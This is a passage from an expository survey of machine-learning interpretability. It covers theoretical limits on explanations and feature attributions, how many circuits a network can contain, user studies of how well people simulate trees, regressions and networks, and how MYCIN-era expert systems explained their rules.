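Rao makes a stronger claim about random functions that is false as printed. It implies that for nearly every function of ten binary inputs, all explanations of up to roughly 1,014 bits get at least a quarter of the 1,024 input combinations wrong. But an explanation could store the first 614 answers and use the more common of yes and no for the other 410. This takes about 615 bits plus a short program and gets at most 205 combinations, or 20%, wrong. The proof works only for explanations of up to about 170 bits.

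Rao's results on smooth functions are more useful. Suppose every input lies between 0 and 1, and moving a given distance changes the output by at most that distance. An explanation can divide the inputs into a grid and give one output for each cell. Keeping every error below 0.1 takes 64 cells for a model with two inputs and 16¹⁰, or about a trillion, for one with ten. Rao also states a lower bound for all smooth functions, which can't be right, because a single number explains a constant function exactly. But some smooth functions do need explanations that grow this quickly with the number of inputs. If the real data occupy only a ten-dimensional surface among a thousand inputs, though, the growth in the number of cells depends on the ten dimensions rather than the thousand inputs.

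Rao concludes from these results that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error. That holds if the error must be negligible even on the worst input. A regulator who would accept an explanation that fails once in a billion cases may be able to have all three.

### Scores for the inputs

Feature attribution methods score each input's contribution to one output rather than reproduce the whole function. SHAP, one of the most widely used, averages how much the output changes when an input's value in the case being explained replaces values from a baseline, such as the training data. Integrated Gradients adds up the output's sensitivity to each input along a path from a baseline to that case.

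Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

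The trouble is easy to see with one input. Suppose that an applicant earns £50,000 and that the baseline consists of two customers, who earn £20,000 and £80,000. Two models give these credit scores:

| Income | £20,000 | £40,000 | £50,000 | £60,000 | £80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Both models output 0.5 for the applicant and average 0.3 on the baseline, so any complete method attributes 0.2 to income in both. But a small pay rise would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B.

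Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen for any attribution and any behaviour near the case. They assume that the input can vary continuously, that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of the case, and that the class of models is rich enough to join any local behaviour to straight-line pieces elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks usually meet the last condition, but linear models don't, and for them the scores are reliable.

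Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide whether raising an input would raise the output. Let sensitivity be the lowest probability, over all models for which it would, that they say so. Let specificity be the lowest probability, over all the other models, that they correctly say it wouldn't. The theorem is that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin already achieves a total of 1.

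These are worst cases, and training might avoid the worst models. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They tested whether attributions could predict which way to change an input and whether the model was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only small changes to the input, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

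Their remedy is to ask a precise question and run the model repeatedly. Suppose the output never changes by more than the input does, and someone wants to know whether changing one input by up to 0.05 can change the output by 0.01. By their formula, five random trials detect such an effect with a probability of at least 92%. For ten inputs at once, about 20,000 trials are enough for a probability above 90%. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

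### When an explanation rules anything out

The theorem does not show whether the failures come from these methods or from networks. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, find similar failures in other methods, and in decision trees.

They imagine someone who knows a model's class and has seen its output for one case. An explanation is informative if it can rule out some pattern of outputs on other cases that was still possible given that knowledge. For a linear model, the output and its rate of change in each direction determine the entire function. If the function may also have tiny wiggles, those rates rule out no pattern of outputs on other cases, because a wiggle can have any slope.

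| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Rates of change | Differentiable functions in general | Functions whose slopes are limited and change gradually |
| SHAP scores | Trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Another input with a different output | Trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| The nearest input with a different output | | Trees of any depth |

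SHAP fails for deep trees because its scores depend only on the average output and on inputs that share at least one value with the case being explained. A deep enough tree can put any finite set of other cases into tiny leaves that contain none of those inputs. It can then give those cases any outputs without affecting the scores. Adding SHAP scores for finitely many more cases doesn't help.

A rule that guarantees the output for every input it covers is informative for decision trees of any depth, but a rule with exceptions isn't. Rules with this guarantee resemble sufficient reasons, and the nearest input with a different output resembles a minimum change. Both are hard to compute for neural networks. Günther and colleagues note that programs used in practice look for a nearby input with a different output, without guaranteeing that it is the nearest.

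Their standard is strict because an explanation counts as informative only if it rules something out with certainty. Someone who has good reason to think that a model's output rarely changes abruptly could still learn something from SHAP scores. Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version of the standard for future work.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution scores for separate inputs can fail even for very simple functions, so it scores groups of inputs instead. Groups help with exclusive-or, for example, because the two inputs together determine the output but neither has a fixed effect of its own.

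Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider correlated inputs. If income and debt are closely related, retraining a model with a different random seed can change which of them it relies on more, and any fixed ranking of the two is then wrong about one of the models. They found such unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They recommend averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. However, the average describes the group of models, and a bank uses only one of them. The instability comes from the data and the training, and simple models have it too. For example, Lasso, a method for fitting linear models, may keep one of two matching inputs and drop the other.

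### How many mechanisms one network has

People who study a network's internal parts can avoid some of these problems because they use more information than the outputs, but they may find too many explanations. The exclusive-or network in which Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits, or parts that compute exclusive-or on their own, had only two hidden layers of three units each. They found each circuit by deleting the rest of the network and checking that what remained still computed exclusive-or. They then listed the logic gates that each unit's activations could represent.

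They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for units that could carry out its steps. To test a match, they replaced a unit's activation with the one it had for a different input and checked whether the output changed as it should under the algorithm. They tried only two algorithms but found 159 perfect matches, some for each.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits.

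Many of these circuits exist because the networks have redundant parts. A random forest would have a similar problem, since many different groups of its trees might reach the same decisions on their own. But each tree would still have one readable set of tests, whereas each circuit in the exclusive-or network had hundreds of possible interpretations.

The number of readings also depends on how freely researchers may translate activations into the steps of an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted translation can match any network to any algorithm. One of their experiments used untrained language models with random weights. A flexible enough translation matched these models, with 100% accuracy, to an algorithm for completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop,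 John gave a drink to" with the right name.

In such a case, the translation performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. Restricting translations to linear ones avoids this result, but would miss anything that a network stores non-linearly. Counting the translation's length as part of the explanation would penalise a translation that contains the whole algorithm, but wouldn't settle how much extra length a gain in accuracy is worth. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler translations were enough as training progressed, so a short translation may be some evidence that a network has learned the algorithm.

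### Follow-up studies on larger models

Méloux and colleagues could list every circuit only because their networks were tiny. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that larger networks can also have several accurate circuits with little overlap for the same task. The proof again relies on counting, since there are so many possible circuits that some very different ones must produce nearly the same output. A small difference in output doesn't change the answer if the network scores that answer clearly above the alternatives.

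Different circuits might still carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models had to continue a sequence by copying, so the right answer after "A B C D … A B C" was D. The researchers used common words for some circuits and rare words for others, and repeated each extraction three times.

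The circuits had different connections, but a circuit found with rare words generally worked on common ones too. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also trained small networks to use different parts for two rules, and their tests detected the difference. They conclude that the search method picks one of many interchangeable circuits, though they didn't look for differences within individual components.

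*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports the opposite result when the method of analysis varies. It combined seven choices on which researchers could reasonably differ, and the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. The number of explanations varies with the case and the method, so researchers can't assume that the first circuit they find is the only one.

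Méloux and colleagues suggest that having several explanations may be acceptable if each one predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities but make identical predictions. One accurate circuit may be enough to predict a network's outputs, but someone who wants to remove a harmful behaviour needs to know about the alternatives, because deleting one circuit could leave another that produces the same behaviour.

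### Limits from the function and limits from the form

A tree and a network that give the same output for every input have the same Kolmogorov complexity and the same SHAP scores. The limits on exact short descriptions and on what SHAP scores reveal therefore come from the function, or from the range of functions the model might compute. Rewriting a network as an equivalent set of rules would not remove these limits.

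Uncertainty about the mechanism depends much more on the model's form. People can read from a rule list which tests it uses and in what order, but to explain a network's weights they have to choose the units of explanation and decide what those units represent.

Once people have settled on a notation, form also affects length, and symbolic forms are not always shorter. For the odd-number function, for example, the tree is far larger than the network.

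A shallow tree also has the advantage of being visibly simple. Anyone can see that a tree of depth three has at most eight different outputs, and SHAP scores are informative about the tree because readers know this. A network might compute the same function, but someone would have to prove that it was equally simple before readers could draw the same conclusions from the same scores.

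## Experiments on how well people follow each kind of model

Researchers test whether people can follow a model by giving it to them and setting them tasks. Most experiments use forward simulation, counterfactual simulation, or both. In forward simulation, a participant sees an input and works out what the model will output. In counterfactual simulation, the participant works out how a change to the input would affect the output, or looks for a change that would produce a different output.

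### A tree, a regression and a network

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave both tasks to 1,000 people recruited online. Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network, in random order. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and turns the total into a probability. The researchers trained the models on four synthetic datasets with two, three or five numerical inputs, given names like "a" and "b" so that nobody could draw on knowledge of the subject. The datasets were simple enough for all three kinds of model to classify the test data perfectly.

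The tree appeared as a flow chart. For the regression, participants filled in a worksheet. They multiplied each input by its weight, added the products and a constant, put the total into a formula, and answered yes if the result was at least 0.5. The worksheet for the network repeated the multiplying and adding for every unit, with one page per layer. The paper describes the network as having one hidden layer of three units, but the worksheet has two such layers.

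The researchers then asked a "what if" question, in which they changed one input slightly and asked participants for the new output. Participants could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for new ones.

Slack and colleagues analysed the answers of the 930 people who passed a simple addition test and said they had tried throughout. Someone who guessed would be right half the time on each task and a quarter of the time on both.

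| Correct answers out of 930 | Tree | Logistic regression | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| "What if" | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| Both | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

The researchers calculated a p-value for each gap, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if the models were equally easy to follow. They multiplied each p-value by 28, the number of tests they had considered, because running more tests makes it more likely that some gaps will look significant by chance. After this correction, people did significantly better with the tree than with either other model on both tasks, with p-values below one in a hundred million. They also did better with the regression than with the network on the "what if" question (p = 0.003), but the difference on simulation was not significant.

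People did not score significantly better than guessing on the "what if" question about the network. The p-value was 0.78 after the correction but would have been about 0.03 before it, so people may have learned a little about the network that the corrected test was too strict to confirm.

These results support the usual ranking, but most of the tree's advantage seems to come from replacing sums with comparisons, and much less from anything peculiar to networks. The worksheet for the regression was almost the same as the one for a single unit of the network, and only the tree required no arithmetic. On simulation, people gave 161 more correct answers with the tree than with the network, and 125 more than with the regression.

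### Counting the steps

Slack and colleagues also wanted a measure that would apply to any kind of model, since a small network might be easier to follow than a very large tree. They proposed the operation count, the number of arithmetic and logical steps a program performs when it runs the model on an input. They rewrote the prediction programs in Python and counted the steps automatically.

In a tree, each test takes three operations: fetching a value, checking whether the path has ended, and comparing the value with a threshold. The total number of operations depends on how many tests the input goes through. In one of the trees, an input that went through five tests took 17 operations, and another that went through ten took 32. Both figures fit the formula 3d + 2, where d is the number of tests on the path.

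People took longer when a model needed more operations, as the researchers had predicted. Simulating a network sometimes took more than 30 minutes. People's accuracy clearly fell with more operations only for trees, perhaps because the number of operations varied less for the other two models. People consistently failed on the largest networks, and Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with any model that needs more than about 100 operations.

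The formula gives only 3 × 20 + 2 = 62 operations for any input to the twenty-level tree, which has over a million leaves. A person should find it easier to run this tree once than to run one of the largest networks in the experiment once, though those networks had only a handful of hidden units. A tree would need more than 100 operations only if its paths had at least 33 tests. If only the number of operations mattered, a network that took 50 operations would be easier to run than such a tree.

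Nobody has shown that this last comparison holds. The participants never saw a tree or a regression with as many operations as the largest networks, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of operations from that of the kind of model. The measure also counts comparing two numbers and multiplying −85 by −2.42 as one operation each, though most people would find the multiplication much harder.

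Extra complexity may slow people down before it makes them less accurate. Slack and colleagues summarise six experiments by Lage and others on sets of rules, with 900 participants altogether. People took longer with more complicated rules, but the added complexity had no significant effect on how often they were right.

### Tables, trees and rules

People also find some symbolic formats easier than others. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared decision tables, binary trees, ordinary if-then rules, and oblique rules, whose conditions combine several inputs in one formula. A decision table sets out the combinations of conditions in a grid, and each case matches exactly one column. The bank's rule for approving loans would look like this, where a dash means that the condition makes no difference:

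| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can afford the loan | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is reliable | Yes | No | – |
| Decision | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |

The participants were business students who had never used any of these formats. They classified cases, checked statements against a model, and judged whether two models were equivalent. They were more accurate, faster and more confident with tables than with trees or rules, and clearly preferred tables in a vote afterwards. *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, by Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, reports that in the same study larger models made the students slower, less accurate and less confident, and that questions about a model's logic were considerably harder than classifying a case.

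A table, a tree and a set of rules can all express the same function, so the advantage of tables must come from their layout. That advantage might not hold for larger models, because a table with a column for every combination of ten yes-or-no conditions would have 1,024 columns.

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, studied trees alone. They used 11 trees with between 3 and 11 leaves, or end points, that sorted animals into classes such as mammals and birds. Their 69 respondents included data-mining experts, students and other computing specialists, and 52 of them finished the whole survey. Four of the tasks had right and wrong answers:

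| Task | What respondents did | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Work out the class of an animal | 97.6% |
| Validate | Check whether the tree agrees with a statement about a class | 96.0% |
| Explain | Say which values must change, must stay or don't matter for the animal to get another class | 87.7% |
| Discover | Find an unusual property of some members of a class, such as birds that can't fly | 72.8% |

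The first task is forward simulation, and the third is a demanding kind of counterfactual simulation. The scores for classifying are much higher than the 77% for trees in Slack and colleagues' experiment, even though both groups only had to follow branches. Possible reasons are that Piltaver and colleagues' respondents mostly worked in or studied computing, and that their trees were small and used tests with familiar names such as "feathers" and "milk".

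The depth of a question, meaning how far down the tree a respondent had to go to answer it, best predicted how long the answer took. When Piltaver and colleagues increased the depth of classification questions while keeping the tree's other properties fixed, people took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons and rated the question as harder in 16. But when respondents rated the difficulty of whole trees, the average ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves and only 0.57 with the depth of the tree. So a person may find a large tree hard to understand as a whole and still get a quick answer from the top of it. Piltaver and colleagues recommend putting the most important information, and the rules for the most common cases, near the top.

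Respondents also compared pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, with 0 meaning the two were equally easy to comprehend. They preferred a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by an average of 1.92. They preferred meaningful names to meaningless ones by 1.54, so losing the names was nearly as bad as adding six leaves. The largest difference, 2.31, was between a coloured diagram and a plain-text printout of the same tree. These are opinions, and the researchers didn't test whether people made more mistakes with the versions they rated harder to comprehend.

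Experts also scored higher than students, with 96% against 83% on the explaining task and 89% against 64% on the discovery task, which requires more than knowing how to follow a branch. Experiments that use only students or online volunteers may therefore underestimate what trained readers can do.

### Rules against weights

Trees aren't always easier to follow than weighted sums. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, review earlier experiments and find that neither rules nor weights were consistently better. In one experiment, rules made people more precise and reduced their effort, while in another, LIME's linear explanations made a model easier to simulate than rules did. Rawshan and colleagues suspect that which format works better depends on the data and on how people reason with each one.

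The experiments began with 24 students thinking aloud. Students who saw weights either did rough sums or skipped the multiplication and noted which inputs were high and whether each counted for or against an answer. Students who saw a tree followed its branches. When the tree was out of sight, they tried to remember each test in turn, and some remembered the wrong threshold or forgot which input came next.

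The main experiment had 340 participants and more than 27,000 trials. Each person did 40 trials of forward simulation and then 40 of counterfactual simulation. The explanation was visible in some trials, and in others people had to rely on memory. One group saw rules as a tree two or three levels deep, another saw the weights of a logistic regression with three or six inputs, and a third saw a mixture of the two.

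Participants had to predict the output of a small neural network, which classified wines as high or low in quality with 85.0% accuracy and mushrooms as edible or poisonous with 78.2%. The tree and the regression were stand-ins that imitated the network. The researchers chose cases in which each stand-in agreed with the network 90% of the time, so someone who followed a stand-in perfectly would score 90%.

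On the mushroom data, people who could see the rules predicted the network's output correctly 78.7% of the time, compared with 65.6% for those who could see the weights. The mushroom data contained more non-linear relationships, which a tree can represent better than a weighted sum. The mushroom tree was also slightly smaller than the wine tree.

On the wine dataset, people did better with weights than with rules, but in forward simulation this was true only when they worked from memory, scoring 72.3% with weights and 63.9% with rules. People who could see the wine rules scored 74.8%. Taking the rules away significantly lowered scores on both datasets, whereas taking the weights away made no significant difference. It seems to be easier to remember roughly which inputs push the answer up or down than to remember a sequence of exact thresholds. This matters more to a nurse who has to apply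 the rules from memory on a ward round than to an official who has them on the desk.

Counterfactual simulation, in which participants had to change one input so that the network's output changed, was harder. On the wines, they succeeded in 43.6% of trials with weights and 26.8% with rules. There was no significant difference on the mushrooms. A participant could move a wine's alcohol content just past the threshold in the tree and still fail because the network's own boundary was somewhere else, so the low scores don't necessarily mean that people misread the rules. People with rules did tend to make smaller changes. Rawshan and colleagues built a computer model of the participants' reasoning in which larger changes succeeded more often, which suggests that the stand-ins' boundaries were often in the wrong place.

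The experiment therefore measures both how well people read an explanation and how faithful the explanation is to the network. If a bank actually used the tree to make its decisions, the explanation would be faithful, and the only problem would be how well people could read it. Rawshan and colleagues also excluded 300 people who failed questions about how to read the display, nearly as many as took part, so their results describe people who could already read the formats.

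### Whether readable models improve decisions

People often want a readable model so that they can rely on it when it's right and overrule it when it's wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was always a linear regression that used either two or eight features of the apartment. Some participants saw its formula and others saw only its predictions. The researchers picked apartments and rounded the predictions so that every version showed the same prediction for nearly every apartment. Any difference in behaviour on those apartments therefore came from how the model looked.

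The two-feature formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed starting value. As expected, people who saw it were the best at predicting the model's output. People who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst, even compared with people who saw no formula.

Being able to simulate the model didn't make people use it more. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature formula followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model without its formula. They would have done better to follow it, because the model was more accurate than they were on average.

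The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's estimate, which was far too high. People who saw a formula corrected this mistake less than people who didn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices closer to the national average.

In a third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they encountered the model, and the difference disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. They tested this in a fourth experiment by warning some participants that the apartment was unusual. Without the warning, people who saw the formula did worse than the others, as before, but with it they did about as well. This is good evidence that the problem was inattention and that a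 simple warning can fix it.

Burkart, Robert and Huber (2020), in *Are you sure?*, measured how far people change their minds after advice. Eighty participants each guessed the final grades of five Portuguese pupils on a scale from 0 to 20, saw a model's prediction and then guessed again. The weight a person gives to advice is

(second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

Someone who guesses 10, receives the advice 14 and changes the guess to 12 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. One group had a readable linear regression. The other three groups had a random forest, one without an explanation, one with a LIME explanation of each prediction, and one with explanations of three typical pupils.

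| Source of advice | Model's average error | Weight given to advice | Average error of second guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable regression | 4.64 | 0.59 | 5.12 |
| Forest, no explanation | 2.90 | 0.42 | 4.51 |
| Forest, each prediction explained | 2.90 | 0.56 | 3.70 |
| Forest, three examples explained | 2.90 | 0.55 | 3.93 |

Burkart and colleagues conclude that people did not rely more on the interpretable model. That is true when the regression is compared with the explained forests, but people gave the unexplained forest significantly less weight than the regression, even though the researchers had told each group its model's average error and the regression's was much larger. The regression group's final guesses were the least accurate. With only 20 people in each group, the exact figures are uncertain, but the experiment does not support the idea that people make better decisions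 when they can read the model. Explaining the more accurate model worked better. The forest is also a collection of trees, so the comparison is weak evidence about networks.

An explanation can help only if it tells people something they don't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyses two earlier experiments with this in mind. Explanations reliably helped people detect deception, but made little difference when people judged whether a text was positive or negative, because the explanations contained almost nothing useful that the readers had missed. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations to find out what information they lack.

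### Calculation and insight

People can do well on many of these tasks by calculating carefully, without understanding the model. Slack and colleagues print a network worksheet that shows the difference. The inputs were a = −85 and b = −17, the network's answer was no, and the question was what would happen if a changed to −89. In the second hidden layer, whose units turn negative totals into 0, the three totals were −0.83, −221 and −85. The first unit had weights of 0, so changing the inputs couldn't change its total. The other two totals were so far below zero that a small change couldn't make them positive. All three units would still pass on 0, so the answer would still be no.

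Someone who understood the network could see this in seconds without multiplying anything, but a person who didn't could still reach the same answer by redoing every sum or by guessing. A score of 54% doesn't show how many people reasoned in each way, or whether an hour's teaching would have raised it.

The apartment experiments contain a clearer example of insight, though it came from the researchers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read the regression's formula, noticed that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and designed the one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. They say this would have been much harder with a model they couldn't read. Their participants had the same formula but were trying to price apartments, not to find faults. A readable model may be more useful to people checking it than to people using it.

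A more serious limitation is that the models were small. The trees in Piltaver and colleagues' survey had at most 11 leaves, and the networks that people simulated by hand had a few hidden units. At one multiplication per second, a person would need about 32 years to run a network with a billion weights once, so no experiment is needed to show that people can't simulate such a network by hand. They might still learn to predict its outputs in another way.

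*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments of this kind with full-size image networks. Participants studied a few of a network's decisions and then predicted its decisions on new images. Some participants also saw explanations that scored the parts of each image they studied. The task requires no arithmetic and works with networks of any size. In one experiment, 242 people tried to predict a network that distinguished huskies from wolves. The network was biased, so anyone who relied on their own knowledge of the animals would predict it badly. Uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting the networks, which suggests that a wrong explanation is worse than none. People's success at predicting large networks therefore depends heavily on whether researchers can find faithful explanations.

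## Case reports from expert systems built on rules

The trees and rules in those experiments were small, and nobody had to keep them working for years. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers built much larger models, called expert systems, from rules that recorded how specialists solved a problem. The builders later had to teach from these rules, correct them and add to them, and several wrote about what happened.

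### MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands

MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on which bacteria might be causing an infection and which drugs to prescribe. One of its rules applied to round organisms that are negative on the gram stain, a dye test that sorts bacteria into two groups. Under this rule, the two traits are "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism is *Neisseria*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a measure of how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold.

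The program worked backwards from its goals. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could conclude something about identity and checked their conditions. If it lacked the information to check a condition, finding that information became a new goal with its own rules. This continued until the program reached something it had to ask the user. It stored all this in a "history tree", which listed the rules it had tried for each goal and why any of them had failed.

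In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe two commands that read this tree. WHY moves up the tree from a question to the rule that needs the answer, and to the goal behind that rule. HOW moves down from a fact to the rules or answers that established it.

In one consultation, the user typed WHY in response to MYCIN's question about whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The program printed Rule 37 and listed the three conditions it had already established: the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the patient had not caught the infection in hospital, the rule would give evidence of 0.8 that the organism belonged to the family Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY brought up Rule 3, which used the family to identify the organism.

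The user then asked how MYCIN had established that the organism was facultative. It replied that Rule 27 had assigned 0.8 to facultative and 0.2 to anaerobic (unable to grow with oxygen). When the user asked the same about the gram stain, the program printed "You said so" and the number of the question.

These answers were faithful to the program's computation as well as to its output, because MYCIN made them by translating the rules it ran into English. Programmers built every rule from a library of 60 components, and each component had an English template with blanks. If an expert added a rule made of the same components, MYCIN could explain it without anyone writing an explanation.

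### The tetracycline rule

MYCIN has a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under 8. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls puzzling over it soon after he joined the project in 1975, although he remembers the age as 7. He knew what all the words meant but couldn't see why the rule was correct.

The reason is that tetracycline binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a paper he published in 1983, sets out the steps between the rule's condition and its conclusion:

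1. The patient is a young child taking tetracycline.
2. The drug binds to the child's growing bones.
3. The teeth become discoloured.
4. This is an undesirable change to the body.
5. Therefore, don't give tetracycline.

One rule in MYCIN contained only the patient's age and an instruction. MYCIN could print the rule but couldn't explain why it was right. This mattered when Clancey built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. He was surprised by how little MYCIN's explanations could help them.

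The trace is still a good explanation of the program. If MYCIN rejects tetracycline for a six-year-old, it does so because of the rule and the patient's age, and the effect on teeth plays no part in the computation. The trace lacks a justification, meaning grounds for thinking the rule is correct. A network trained on doctors' prescriptions might also learn to avoid tetracycline for young children, but the prescriptions wouldn't contain information about the effect on teeth, so the missing justification is no reason to prefer networks.

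People can do less with a readable rule if they don't know the reason for it. Clancey discusses a rule against giving children tetracycline, and imagines a child whose infection might be fatal without the drug. A doctor who knows that the rule protects the child's teeth can decide to break it, but someone who knows only the rule can't tell whether tetracycline would be more dangerous than the infection.

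Clancey found that doctors very often couldn't explain why the rules they followed were correct, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't reporting steps they normally thought through. Some explanations that helped students were false. For example, medical students learned that bacteria "eat" glucose. Researchers had discredited that account, but it helped students remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain and spine suggests bacterial meningitis.

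A justification also has no natural stopping point. Someone could ask how tetracycline binds to bone, and the answer would soon involve chemistry. Clancey thinks most readers are satisfied once they hear that the drug blackens teeth, because they already know that people don't want that. A good justification connects the rule to something the reader knows, so it has to vary with the reader.

### What the order of the conditions hid

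Some of the missing information was about the program itself. Under one rule, certain bacteria may be causing a patient's meningitis if, among other conditions, the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic. The rule's author included the age condition so that MYCIN wouldn't ask about a child's drinking, though the condition looks like medical evidence. This works only because the program checks the conditions in order. If the two were reversed, the rule would be logically the same, but MYCIN would ask about alcohol first.

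A user who asked WHY would see both conditions but not their different purposes. Clancey found the same problem with the program's overall approach. MYCIN established that a patient had meningitis before it considered whether the meningitis was bacterial, because the people who wrote the rules had put the conditions in that order. The sensible strategy of working from general diagnoses to specific ones was not written in any rule. Sometimes the order of questions reflected no strategy at all. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, so it might ask one question before another just because someone had entered the rule behind it earlier.

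A reader could also study a rule closely and still miss its point. One rule divided the amount of protein in a patient's spinal fluid into five ranges. For each range, it gave certainty factors for or against some or all of four types of meningitis: bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous. An expert summarised the rule by saying that a value below 40 suggests viral meningitis, while one above 100 suggests one of the other three types. To find this pattern in the rule, a reader has to compare the certainty factors across the ranges.

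Names also became less reliable as the rules multiplied. MYCIN's rules used "significance" both for evidence of infection and for cultures free of contamination. The program could perform correctly with the broader meaning, but the rules were harder to understand and change. As with the bank's "reliable", a reader had to check how the rules used the word.

### NEOMYCIN and XPLAIN

Clancey separated three kinds of knowledge that MYCIN's rules mixed together or left out. Strategy is the plan for what to consider next. Structure is the way diseases and symptoms fall into categories. Support is the justification for a rule, such as the effect of tetracycline on teeth.

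He and his colleagues reorganised MYCIN's rules into a new system, NEOMYCIN, which made much of the strategy and structure explicit. One of its general rules is to pursue unusual causes if there are any. When considering bacterial meningitis, NEOMYCIN looks up which bacteria are categorised as unusual causes and investigates those. It can therefore give "these are unusual causes" as its reason for asking about them, whereas MYCIN had only the order of its rules. But the general rules were also ordered, and some of the reasons for that order remained unstated.

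The reorganisation took many hours of discussion with the people who had written MYCIN's original rules. They had not recorded why they arranged conditions as they did, so Clancey and his colleagues worked it out by drawing diagrams of how the rules led to one another. The rules were readable, but reading them was not enough to recover the design.

NEOMYCIN didn't solve the tetracycline problem. Clancey says that none of the systems he compared, including NEOMYCIN, represented support knowledge. He wrote a separate program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by relating their conditions to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, reproduces and causes symptoms. For the rule about alcoholism, the program explained that alcoholics may inhale secretions, which lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the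 lungs, and that alcoholism weakens the body's defences.

Clancey argues that putting those steps into the diagnostic rules would often make diagnosis worse. Doctors usually can't observe how an organism entered the body, and they often infer its route only after identifying the organism. A program that tried to confirm each step would ask questions nobody could answer. He concludes that a system should store the causal account separately, even though it partly repeats the rules.

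William Swartout, a computer scientist at MIT, tried to capture the reasons behind a program while it was being written. He observes in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* that programmers need the knowledge behind a program only when they write it, so it doesn't appear in the code, and translating the code or a trace into English can't recover it. His system, XPLAIN, generated a program from medical facts and general principles and recorded each decision. He used it to generate a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug.

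A system of this kind would derive the tetracycline rule from the fact that the drug discolours growing teeth and the principle that doctors should avoid drugs with undesirable effects. It would save the derivation so that a user could ask for it later. The justification would be only as good as the facts and principles people had supplied. If they had included the claim about bacteria eating glucose, the system could have derived a useful rule and printed a false reason for it.

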